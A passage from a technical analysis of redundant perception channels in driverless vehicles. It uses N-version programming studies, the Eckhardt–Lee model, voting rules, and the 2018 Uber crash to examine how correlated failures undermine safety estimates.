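If five detectors each had YOLOv8n's error rate and failed independently, all five would be wrong on about 0.03% of objects. The other four had different error rates, but no plausible rates would explain why the observed figure was more than a hundred times higher. The shared camera image explains part of the overlap, since any of the detectors could fail on an object that was almost completely hidden in it. Nagao and Machida do not describe the detectors' training data, so we cannot tell from the study how much of the overlap came from that data.

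Five cameras placed 30 centimetres apart fed the same detector. Together they halved the share of objects on which every version was wrong, so the extra views contained useful information. A majority vote did not recover it, scoring only 0.374, compared with 0.522 for the centre camera alone. The side cameras were less accurate at finding the objects visible from the centre, partly because those objects appeared in different positions or were behind something else.

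The team recommends choosing a third detector that is seldom right at the same time as the existing two, because it probably makes different errors. This advice has a similar problem, since a detector that is often wrong also meets the condition. The three detectors with the fewest joint errors, which included SSD, scored lower in combination than RetinaNet alone under every voting rule in the study.

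The 4.4% includes false alarms and wrong labels, so it is not a rate of missed pedestrians, and it comes from simulated streets. But a joint failure rate a hundred times lower would still be 4,400 times the shuttle's target pfd.

### Two complete channels: Mobileye's True Redundancy

The versions in these experiments shared at least their training data or their camera. Mobileye, the company behind the RSS driving rules, proposed separating much more in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). One channel uses only cameras and another uses only radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything that matters for driving and build its own world model. To show that each channel could drive alone, the company ran two development fleets, one without radar or lidar and the other without cameras. In the finished vehicle, the camera channel is the main one and the radar-lidar channel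 is the backup.

Using two complete channels is a much stronger design than adding a lidar to a camera and combining the raw signals in one network. As Mobileye points out, sensors that each contribute part of a single world model complement one another, but neither can replace the other. Two complete channels also let the vehicle continue when one fails. But the same company develops both channels, and both world models pass through the same RSS rules, so a badly chosen braking value would affect both. Radar and lidar also cannot normally read the colour of a traffic light, and Mobileye's account does not cover how the second channel handles traffic lights.

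When Mobileye's researchers proposed RSS, they claimed that separate subsystems need far less test data, and the company makes the same claim about these channels. According to *True Redundancy*, an undated page on Mobileye's website, validating a system that combines its sensors early would take hundreds of millions of hours of data after every software update, while validating a separate channel would take only tens of thousands. Mobileye's 2020 article gives the same figure for separate channels but compares it with millions of hours.

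Independence would give roughly this reduction, from hundreds of millions to tens of thousands. For the shuttle, two independent channels could meet the target of 10⁻⁷ if each had a pfd of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Having enough confidence in both would require about 12,000 failure-free demands on each. One shuttle could collect those in sixteen months, whereas testing the whole system directly would take 3,400 years. The calculation also assumes that the shuttle acts safely whenever at least one channel is right.

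Gottschalk and colleagues show that the saving quickly disappears when the channels' errors are correlated. If both channels have a pfd of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they fail together with a probability of about ρp + p². With a correlation of only 0.01, the shuttle's two channels would fail together on about 3.3 demands in a million, which is 33 times the target. To meet the target at that correlation, each channel would need a pfd of 10⁻⁵, and one shuttle would take about 42 years to demonstrate that for both. With a correlation of 0.6, close to what they measured in their small networks, the second channel would work on only about 40% of the demands where the first failed.

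Mobileye's cameras, radars and lidars differ far more than those networks did, so the correlation may well be much lower, but this is difficult to prove. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a sufficiently low correlation by testing takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For the shuttle, that would be at least 27 million demands, compared with 30 million for the direct test. The figures are close because testers can detect the dangerous kind of correlation only by recording when both channels fail on the same demand, and the direct test counts the same events.

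Mobileye's claim is therefore reasonable for the accuracy of one channel, but not for the safety of the pair. The company could test an updated camera channel separately with tens of thousands of hours of data, but it would still need other evidence that the two channels seldom fail together and that the update had not made them more alike. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. Independent software faults would rarely coincide, but a shared condition, such as a tunnel that blocks the signal, can affect both phones at once.

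### Separate encoders inside one network

A newer proposal, *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026), would put the redundancy inside a single network. It starts from ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which lets designers divide a strict safety requirement between redundant parts, each with a less strict requirement, if those parts are sufficiently independent.

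The proposed network has a separate encoder for each type of sensor, which turns the sensor's signals into lists of numbers in a shared internal representation. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, combines these numbers by a learned weighting called attention. Decoders then turn the result into object positions or driving commands. If a camera fails, the other encoders still supply information. Kirchner and colleagues compare separate encoders to independent subsystems, and attention to the voting in a conventional safety system.

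Both comparisons are weak. The sensors share everything after the encoders, so a fault in the transformer or a decoder can corrupt the output even if every encoder works correctly. Attention also differs from a fixed vote because nobody has specified how it should handle convincing but wrong data from a sensor.

Joint training creates another shared cause of failure. It adjusts all the encoders together to reduce the error of the final output, so no encoder has to be sufficient on its own. If the camera usually makes a pedestrian obvious, the network may learn little about detecting pedestrians by lidar. Developers can reduce this by hiding one sensor at a time during training, but every encoder still learns from the same scenes, labels and measure of success.

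Kirchner and colleagues outline an implementation that separates the channels less than their general design does. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image, fills in the gaps, and gives the combined data to one vision encoder. The other encoder processes text, such as the driver's requests. The camera and lidar therefore share an encoder and everything after it, and an alignment error between them would directly affect the combined image. The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work.

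The design could still help the shuttle keep working with a dirty lens, and its developers could test that by disconnecting each sensor in turn. For the safety calculation, however, they should count the whole network as one channel. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion about any single network that combines all the sensors, because testers can assess it only as a whole. Disconnecting the camera would show whether the lidar data are sufficient without it, but not what happens when both sensors are working and the shared network discards the man with the mattress.

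## Measuring how often the channels fail together

The shuttle's safety argument needs a figure for how often its camera channel and its radar-lidar channel both miss the same obstacle. Much of the evidence on how to estimate it comes from ordinary software.

### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson ran each of the 27 missile-defence programs on a million random inputs for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Littlewood, Popov and Strigini used the results in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) to calculate how groups of three programs would perform with a majority vote, which gives a wrong answer when at least two of the three do. On average, a single program failed on 698 inputs in a million and a group of three failed on 37. If failures had been independent, each pair within a group would have failed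 together on about 0.5 inputs in a million at most, and the group on about 1.5. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of 19, but the rate was still about 25 times what independence would have given. Both figures matter, because either one quoted alone can be used to argue for or against diversity.

Twenty-seven programs is a small sample. Writing several versions of a program costs several times as much as writing one, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost was a major issue until language models made code cheap. Meine van der Meulen avoided this cost by using programs from the Online Judge, a website in Valladolid where anyone can submit programs to solve set problems. By May 2004 it had collected about 2.5 million submissions, mostly from people between 18 and 25. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of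 Programs* (2008) analysed 36,123 programs for one problem and then 89,402 programs for 60 problems. Van der Meulen and Revilla calculated how much more reliable a pair of programs is than a single one, counting a pair as failing only if both programs fail.

How often two programs fail together depends on how reliable each one is. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), reports that pairs of reliable programs were on average about 100 times better than one program, while unreliable programs failed almost independently. If each program fails on one demand in ten, even a pair with independent failures is only ten times better than one program. If each fails on one in 100,000, a pair with independent failures would be 100,000 times better, far more than the hundredfold improvement reported. Pairing programs written in different languages (C, C++ and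 Pascal) helped only slightly.

These were small competition programs written under uncontrolled conditions, but the two bodies of data roughly agree, and Bloomfield and colleagues summarise them as an average improvement of one or two orders of magnitude. Applied to a shuttle channel with a pfd of 10⁻³, that would give the pair a pfd of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, which is short of the shuttle's target of 10⁻⁷.

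An average gain is also a poor prediction for any particular pair. Littlewood and colleagues looked at a second experiment, which Eckhardt and others published in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It tested 20 versions of one program on about 900,000 inputs each, in six operating states that included simulated sensor failures. The gain from a majority vote of three differed enormously between the states:

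| Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| 73 | 17 | 4 times |
| 83 | 17 | 5 times |
| 472 | 140 | 3 times |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

Voting helped least in the four states where the versions were most reliable. Knight and Leveson's data show nearly the opposite. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from that pool one at a time, to imitate a better development process, the gain first fell from 19 to 7 and then rose unevenly, to 92 after fifteen removals. They concluded that better versions can be either more or less dependent on one another, and that it is very difficult to predict which. A supplier who improves both of the shuttle's channels therefore can't assume that the benefit of having two remains.

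Two studies of commercial products also do not give the probability that two products fail on the same demand. In the first, described by Van der Meulen, Gashi examined bug reports for four database products and found very few bugs that affected more than one. In the second, Hatton and Roberts gave the same data to nine seismic-analysis packages, whose results disagreed in the first or second decimal place because of software errors.

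### Why separate development does not make failures independent

The usual explanation for channels failing together is that some demands are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee expressed this idea in a short mathematical form in the 1980s.

Imagine all the detectors that competent teams might build for the shuttle, and pick one at random. Let θ(x) be the chance that it fails on a particular demand x. A pedestrian in a bright coat at noon has a very low θ, and the man carrying a mattress has a much higher one. Now pick a second detector, separately. On that one demand the two failures are independent, so the chance that both detectors fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all the demands that the shuttle meets in service gives the pair's probability of failure:

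$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

E means the average over demands. The first term on the right is what independence predicts, since E[θ] is the average pfd of one detector. The second term, the variance, measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread. It is zero if every demand is equally hard and positive otherwise. So even if two teams work separately and share nothing, their detectors will on average fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and nearly always more often.

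Suppose 99% of the shuttle's demands are easy, with θ = 0.0001, and 1% are hard, with θ = 0.1. One channel's pfd is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

and the pair's is

0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1² ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

If the channels failed independently, the probability of both failing on a demand would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The real figure is about 80 times higher. The second channel still makes the shuttle about 11 times safer than one channel would, which is close to the lower end of the range found with real programs. But at 4,000 demands a year, both channels miss the same obstacle about once every two and a half years, whereas multiplying the two pfds would predict about once in 200 years.

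Nearly all of these joint misses occur on the hard 1% of demands, but developers usually have plenty of ordinary driving data and very little data on the hard demands. If more ordinary data reduced θ on the easy demands tenfold, one channel's pfd would fall by about 8% and the pair's would barely change. Halving θ on the hard demands would cut the pair's pfd to a quarter.

The model describes the average over all pairs of channels that might have been built, but the shuttle has only one pair, which may fail together more or less often than that average. The model also assumes that the teams worked separately. If both channels learned from the same recordings, their failures may be linked even on a single demand, and they will then probably fail together more often than the formula gives.

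Nobody can measure θ from a single detector, because it either fails on a demand or doesn't. Van der Meulen complained that the model had been useful in philosophical discussion but had never really been applied, which was one reason he wanted thousands of programs for the same problem. Developers of learned perception have an advantage because they can retrain a detector many times with different data and starting weights, then count how many versions miss each obstacle. This would estimate θ for their own methods, but not for another supplier's.

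### When one channel's hard cases are easy for the other

Eckhardt and Lee's formula uses a single θ, as if both channels came from the same pool of possible detectors. Littlewood and Miller extended it to two different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. It can also be negative, when the demands that are hard for one method are easier than usual for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than independence would predict.

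The shuttle's cameras and its radar-lidar channel might come close to this. Suppose that 1% of demands occur in low sun, which is hard only for the cameras, and another 1% involve people standing against metal railings, whose reflections are hard only for the radar and lidar. As before, a hard demand has a θ of 0.1 and an easy one 0.0001. Each channel still has a pfd of 1.1 × 10⁻³, as in the first calculation, but both now fail together on 2.1 demands in ten million. That is nearly six times less often than if they failed independently, and almost 500 times less often than when they shared their hard cases.

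So a designer looking for diversity should check whether two channels are likely to fail on different demands, because channels can be built differently and still fail on the same ones. For example, writing the competition programs in different languages hardly changed which inputs made them fail.

However, the favourable result is fragile because it depends on the assumption that no demand is hard for both channels. That assumption is easy to make here because the numbers are invented.

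### Estimating joint failures from records

Engineers can run two real channels on the same demands and sort the results into four groups: both detected the obstacle, only the first missed it, only the second missed it, or both missed it. The size of the last group divided by the number of demands estimates the probability that both channels fail on the same demand.

The shuttle's log records what its channels detected, so an obstacle that both missed may leave no entry unless the shuttle hit it. The engineers therefore need a separate record of what was in the street. They might place test obstacles themselves, add sensors that neither channel uses, or have people check the recordings. If the labels come from software that starts with one channel's detections, they can omit obstacles that both channels missed, and the comparison will not count those failures.

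The measured rate of joint failure also depends on the unit of counting. Nagao and Machida give the example of two detectors and a picture with three objects. Both detect a person, only one detects a motorbike, and neither detects a dog. Counting by picture makes this a joint failure, because neither detector found everything, while counting by object gives one joint failure out of three. They prefer to count objects, but they calculate the share of joint errors in each picture and then average over pictures. A pedestrian whom every detector misses therefore counts as a whole joint error if she is alone in the picture, and as a twentieth of one if the picture has 19 other objects. That may be fine for comparing detectors, but for the shuttle, missing her is one failed demand in either case.

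Suppose ten shuttles collect 30,000 demands in nine months and the results match the first calculation:

| Conditions | Demands | Camera misses | Radar-lidar misses | Joint misses | Joint misses expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 29,700 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Hard | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 30,000 | 33 | 33 | 3 | 0.036 |

The expected figure is the product of the two channels' misses divided by the number of demands. In the bottom row, there are three joint misses against an expected 0.036, which is strong evidence that the channels do not fail independently. Within the hard conditions, however, the three joint misses match the expected figure exactly, so the dependence in the bottom row comes entirely from mixing easy demands with hard ones.

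Separating the conditions also lets the engineers predict what happens when the mixture changes. If winter triples the share of hard demands to 3%, the joint failure rate will also triple, to about 3 in 10,000, although neither channel has become worse. The engineers could not predict this from a single overall correlation. They should define the conditions before they look at the misses, because afterwards they can always find some description that fits only the failures.

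With only three events in this example, the joint failure rate could be as high as 2.6 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, more than twice the estimate.

The 3/p rule for failure-free testing can be rearranged to bound the joint failure rate. If the engineers see no joint misses in n independent demands, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 30,000 demands this bound is 10⁻⁴. For 3,000 it is 10⁻³, which is of little use because the channels cannot fail together more often than either fails alone, and each channel's pfd is only 1.1 × 10⁻³.

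Examining only the demands that the cameras missed saves labelling work but produces no more information. If the radar and lidar detected all 33 of those obstacles, the same rule limits their failure rate on such demands to about 9%. Multiplying that by the cameras' miss rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³ again gives a limit of about 10⁻⁴ for all the channels failing together.

Staged tests give a tighter bound for the conditions they cover. If the engineers stage 3,000 demands in the known hard conditions and see no joint miss, they can bound the joint failure rate there at 0.1%. Those conditions make up 1% of service, so they contribute at most 10⁻⁵ to the overall rate. The tests do not change the bound for the other conditions.

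### Why ordinary data reveal little about rare demands

In the earlier favourable case, low sun is hard for the cameras and metal railings are hard for the radar and lidar. We can add another kind of demand, such as a child lying partly under a parked car, which makes up only 1 in 10,000 demands and which each channel misses a tenth of the time.

The pair's failure probability rises from 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. This is almost equal to the product of the two channels' pfds, so even an analyst with perfect data would calculate a correlation of about zero between their failures. But the pair's failure probability is 12 times the target, and more than four-fifths of its joint failures come from this rare kind of demand. The negative covariance on common demands cancels the positive covariance on rare ones in the average, which does not reduce the risk to the child.

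With imperfect data, the analyst would probably never find out. A test of 3,000 ordinary demands has a 74% chance of including none of the rare kind. Even a test of 30,000 would include only about three, and most likely neither channel would miss any of them.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate failure independence, for the same reason that testing alone cannot validate an extreme failure rate. They also see no strong reason to believe in it. They cite an accident in which a pedestrian was thrown under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and ask whether any test set would have included such a case. They suspect that the distribution of hard cases has a "fat tail", so that even after developers have dealt with many strange situations, the remaining ones still matter. However, they think it is feasible to gain modest confidence in independence and to detect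 signs that it is absent. The table of 30,000 demands shows such signs.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar view about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that failures are independent at extreme levels of reliability, and that informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. There is little reason to be more optimistic about learned perception.

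### What is known about perception channels

The measurements by Gottschalk and colleagues and by Nagao and Machida suggest strong dependence between learned detectors. But neither team compared a camera with a radar or a lidar, so their results don't include a figure for channels with different physics. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance published by the University of York, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov advise designers not to assume independence and to base estimates of failure correlation on experimental data where possible.

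A worked design for trains shows how much depends on that advice. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) consider freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres an hour on ordinary open railways with no staff on board. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the hazard that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. The limit is no stricter because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

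The detector is a module with two channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. The complete system has three such modules, with differently trained networks and different image-processing software, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

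The calculation goes as follows:

1. Each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that neither kind of channel can yet do better than 0.02.
2. If the two channels in a module fail independently, the module misses with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. If the three modules also fail independently, all of them miss with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
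4. The train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, so the hazard rate is about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

That is almost 300 times better than the limit, with only cameras. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system is already certifiable. Their paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. This error does not affect the final figure.

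The result comes from multiplying six probabilities of 0.04, so it assumes that the six channels fail independently, although they all look at the same track in visible light. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how sensitive the result is to this assumption. Suppose each module still misses 0.16% of obstacles on average, but 1% of obstacles are hard and each module misses a tenth of those. All three modules will then miss the same obstacle about once in 100,000 demands. The hazard rate becomes about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is eight times the limit and about 2,400 times the published figure, even though each module would perform the same in tests.

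Gleirscher and colleagues accept that fog, snow or a sandstorm could blind both cameras in a module, and expect at least one channel to recognise the bad images and stop the train. For the remaining failures, they propose a statistical test of whether the channels are independent, rather than assuming that they are. For every test image, an existing algorithm finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two sets of observations are related, then compares the two channels' pixels over the whole set of images. If the pixels are related, the developers retrain or redesign the network. The paper gives no result from this test.

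Even a good result would not show what is required for the calculation, because two channels may rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark object against a dark background. The channels could also fail the test for a harmless reason, since two channels that correctly detect a cow will probably both use the pixels where the cow is. Because the test uses sample images, it has the same difficulty with rare obstacles as any other test on ordinary data.

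Their method for finding types of obstacle that the network misses has the same limitation. It borrows from the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone must buy to collect every type of coupon. Testers divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, then draw random obstacle images until they have seen every class. They then assume that there is one more class, which the network misses, and calculate how many images they would need to draw to see it too. This is a sensible way to organise a search, but testers would need about three million independent draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a class that makes up one obstacle in a million, however they classify the others.

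EN 50129, the railway standard for safety-related electronics, gives less credit for redundancy than the calculation does. As Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge, it allows that credit only against random hardware faults, not against design mistakes or imperfect learning.

The calculation would be much stronger if it used a measured joint failure rate instead of the product of the channels' individual rates. With two demands a day and a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, all three modules can miss the same obstacle on at most about 1.2 demands in a million. Showing that directly would need 2.5 million demands without a joint miss, which would take one train about 3,400 years.

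## Combining channels and resolving disagreement

The shuttle's miss rate equals the rate at which both channels fail together only if the shuttle brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle. That rule also makes the shuttle brake for every false alarm from either channel, so designers often choose a different rule.

### Rules for a yes-or-no decision

Suppose each channel answers one question: must the shuttle brake now? Each misses 1.1 × 10⁻³ of demands, as before, and raises a false alarm on one opportunity in 1,000. An opportunity is an occasion on which a channel could report an obstacle that isn't there, such as a shadow or a cloud of steam. The shuttle meets 100 of them an hour. In the best case, the channels make their mistakes independently:

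| Rule | Misses per demand | False alarms per opportunity | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10 hours |
| Brake if either of two channels reports an obstacle | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 5 hours |
| Brake only if both of two channels report it | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 hours |
| Brake if two of three channels report it | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | About 3,300 hours |

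Over a year of 4,000 hours, a shuttle that stops on any alarm makes about 800 false stops, while one that uses two-of-three voting makes about one. A shuttle with two channels that stops only when both agree makes the fewest false stops, but it misses twice as many obstacles as a shuttle with one channel, so adding the second channel makes it more dangerous.

False stops matter for safety as well as comfort. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) has a separate safety requirement on braking for objects that do not exist, and recommends majority voting partly because it reduces both kinds of error.

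The results in the table get worse when the channels find the same cases hard. With the previous section's invented figures, acting on any alarm misses about 10⁻⁴ of demands, and the shuttle still makes a false stop every five hours. Two-of-three voting misses about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, which is only four times better than one channel.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that if each subsystem misses with probability p, a two-of-three vote misses with probability at most 3cp², where c is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would if their failures were independent. With independent failures c is 1, but the shuttle's shared hard cases raise it to about 80. The same formula applies to false alarms. If clouds of steam cause joint false alarms in the shuttle's channels as often as hard obstacles cause joint misses, two-of-three voting will give a false stop roughly every 35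 hours.

A designer with only two channels can make one primary and the other advisory. Suppose the shuttle brakes hard when the cameras detect an obstacle, but slows gently to half speed when only the radar and lidar detect one. A false alarm from the radar and lidar then causes a short delay instead of an emergency stop. If the cameras miss a real obstacle that the radar and lidar detect, the lower speed lets the shuttle's backup guard stop it in less distance. Without that guard, the shuttle would still hit the obstacle unless slowing down gave the cameras enough time to detect it.

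Software can also add up the channels' confidence scores instead of counting votes, as the best of the traffic-sign systems did. One network with high confidence can then outweigh two with low confidence. If one gives 0.98 to a limit of 80 km/h, and the other two each give 0.45 to a limit of 30 and 0.05 to 80, the total is 1.08 for 80 and at most 0.92 for 30. This method works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Gao and colleagues warn that it may not be, and in the earlier experiment with pairs of small networks, the errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident.

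### Why lists of objects are hard to vote on

A perception channel normally produces a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label. Before software can count votes, it has to work out which entries in different lists describe the same object.

Suppose a shuttle with three channels approaches the man with the mattress. The cameras place him at 12.0 metres, the lidar at 12.8 and the radar at 11.5. If the software treats entries within 1 metre of each other as the same object, the camera entry matches both the lidar and radar entries, but those two don't match each other. The software may find one man or two, depending on the order in which it compares the lists. A wider limit would fix this case, but it might also merge a child with the parent walking beside her.

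The lists also arrive at different times. At 25 kilometres an hour, the shuttle travels 0.7 metres in a tenth of a second. If a cyclist is riding towards it at 5 metres per second and the cameras' result is a tenth of a second older than the lidar's, the cameras' result places the cyclist about 1.2 metres too far away, which is enough to prevent a match. The software can correct for this by moving every object along its predicted path to a common moment, but a wrong prediction can also cause a mismatch.

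A missing radar entry may mean that the radar found nothing at that spot or that a van blocked its view. Suppose mud blinds one of the three channels and the voting software counts its missing output as "no obstacle". The two-of-three rule then requires both remaining channels to detect an obstacle, and even if their errors are independent, the shuttle misses about twice as many obstacles as it would with a single working channel.

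Planned paths are no easier to compare than object lists. Two channels may disagree because one plans a safe path to the left of a bollard and the other plans a safe path to the right. Averaging the two paths would produce one that hits the bollard.

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, model disagreement between channels in a driverless motorway system. Three complete channels send driving commands to two identical voting units, which accept commands that match closely enough. If no two channels match, the units start a stopping manoeuvre stored in advance, which may not end safely. The model also includes a "bad majority", in which two faulty channels agree on the same dangerous command. If only one channel is still producing commands, the units follow it, so a single faulty channel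 can then cause an accident.

Designers can avoid the matching problem by having each channel decide for itself whether the situation is dangerous, then voting only on those decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed this for three subsystems. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a similar approach in BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets a driver stop supervising in limited conditions. A "comfort channel" drives the car using all the sensors combined. Each sensor channel also supplies its own safety limit, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of these limits.

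The sensor channels in such a system don't have to agree on what is in the road. However, if only one of them detects an obstacle, the fallback does not trigger, and the car depends on the comfort channel, whose combined model might not include the obstacle.

### Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

Some driving decisions have more than two possible answers. For example, three channels may give three different shapes for the lane ahead, and the vehicle has to follow one of them. In 2024, Mobileye presented a rule for such cases called Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF). The Primary and the Fallback each work out the lane, while the Guardian only checks whether the Primary's lane is valid. If it passes, the vehicle follows the Primary's lane. Otherwise, it follows the Fallback's.

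The slides for the talk, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state a theorem about this rule. If each part fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε², just as a majority vote does. Going through the possible failures shows why:

| What fails | What the vehicle does | Result |
|---|---|---|
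| Primary only | Rejects the Primary and follows the Fallback | Safe |
| Guardian only | Rejects a good Primary and follows the Fallback | Safe |
| Fallback only | Follows the Primary | Safe |
| Primary and Guardian | Accepts a bad Primary, although the Fallback is right | Unsafe |
| Primary and Fallback | Rejects a bad Primary and follows a bad Fallback | Unsafe |
| Guardian and Fallback | Rejects a good Primary and follows a bad Fallback | Unsafe |

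The rule therefore fails when at least two of the three parts fail on the same demand. If each part has the shuttle's miss rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³, the rule fails on about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ of demands when the parts fail independently and 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ when they share the hard cases. Both figures are the same as for two-of-three voting. Mobileye also points out that the two rules are identical for a yes-or-no decision such as braking. The vehicle does what the camera and radar indicate if they agree, and if they disagree, the lidar's output must match one of them and so decides the majority.

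Independence is the hardest assumption to justify, especially between the Primary and the Guardian. If both rely on cameras, for example, low sun can hide the lane markings from both. If the Guardian accepts one in ten of the Primary's bad lanes, the vehicle will follow a bad lane on about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, however good the Fallback is.

The theorem also assumes that a lane is either valid or invalid, but in practice somebody has to decide how many centimetres of error are acceptable. Tightening that limit makes the Guardian reject more good lanes and accept fewer bad ones, and the theorem requires both kinds of mistake to be rare. It also assumes that the Fallback is ready at once and that the switch works. In one of the doer-checker-fallback designs that Drago and colleagues model, the checker compares the commands each channel sent with those the switching unit received, because a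 faulty computer can send different values to different recipients.

Even a correct switch can interrupt the journey or make the ride less comfortable. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs in simulation after introducing faults into the primary channel. The most basic design activated its fallback whenever the safety channel predicted a collision, so the vehicle could not continue its journey. Another design, which cautiously combined the channels' estimates of free road, could continue after the primary channel missed or misplaced an object, but had to stop when the primary planned an unsafe path. A guard using Mobileye's RSS rules failed to reach the destination in two tests with a pedestrian walking in the vehicle's lane, because it had no planner of its own to find a way around the pedestrian. Both the switches and the sudden RSS restrictions made the ride much less comfortable.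 These tests help compare what happens after a disagreement, but they do not measure how often real channels would disagree.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a vote among several learned perception models, with a simpler, non-AI perception path that the vehicle can fall back on when the models disagree. If they all make the same mistake, they still agree, so the vote alone would not trigger the fallback.

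### Fusing all the data into one world model

Instead of voting, a designer can use sensor fusion, which combines the data from all the sensors in a single world model. Mobileye says this is common practice in the industry and that its two-channel True Redundancy design is an alternative. Fusion can use evidence that would be too weak from any one sensor. For example, a vague shape in the camera image and only three lidar returns from the same spot may together be enough to identify a pedestrian. But a fused system has no second world model to compare with the first.

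Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that training one network on all the sensors can also waste their redundancy. They construct an example in which three sensors each report a yes-or-no answer and are independently wrong with a small probability ε. Two sensors, representing radar and lidar, are easy to interpret. The third represents the camera, and a network has to learn a more complicated code to interpret it. If developers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error falls to the order of ε². If they train one network on all three sensors, the error stays at ε until they have trained it for about 1/ε times as long as the camera system alone would need, which is 1,000 times as long if ε is one in 1,000.

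This is probably because the two easy sensors already give the right answer on almost every training example, so the network gains little from learning to use the camera. The example assumes independent errors, which favours voting, and it concerns training time rather than the best result a fused network could reach. Mobileye also sells the separated design. Still, the example shows that a network connected to three sensors may not learn to use all three.

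### The 2018 Uber crash

The Uber collision in Arizona, which killed Elaine Herzberg, shows how fusion can lose information that the sensors have already collected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, obtained the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software labelled her and where it expected her to go:

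| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
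| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from what objects with that label usually do. It ignored the earlier positions whenever the label changed, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore appeared in the world model as a series of new objects, either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

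Radar estimated the pedestrian's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. The world model lost the radar's speed estimate, its most useful measurement, even though both sensors were working. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the fusion software gave some tracking methods priority over others and also considered how recent each observation was.

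The car had time to stop. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. From 45 miles an hour, a stop within both limits takes about 42 metres, ignoring any delay before braking begins. When the lidar first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away.

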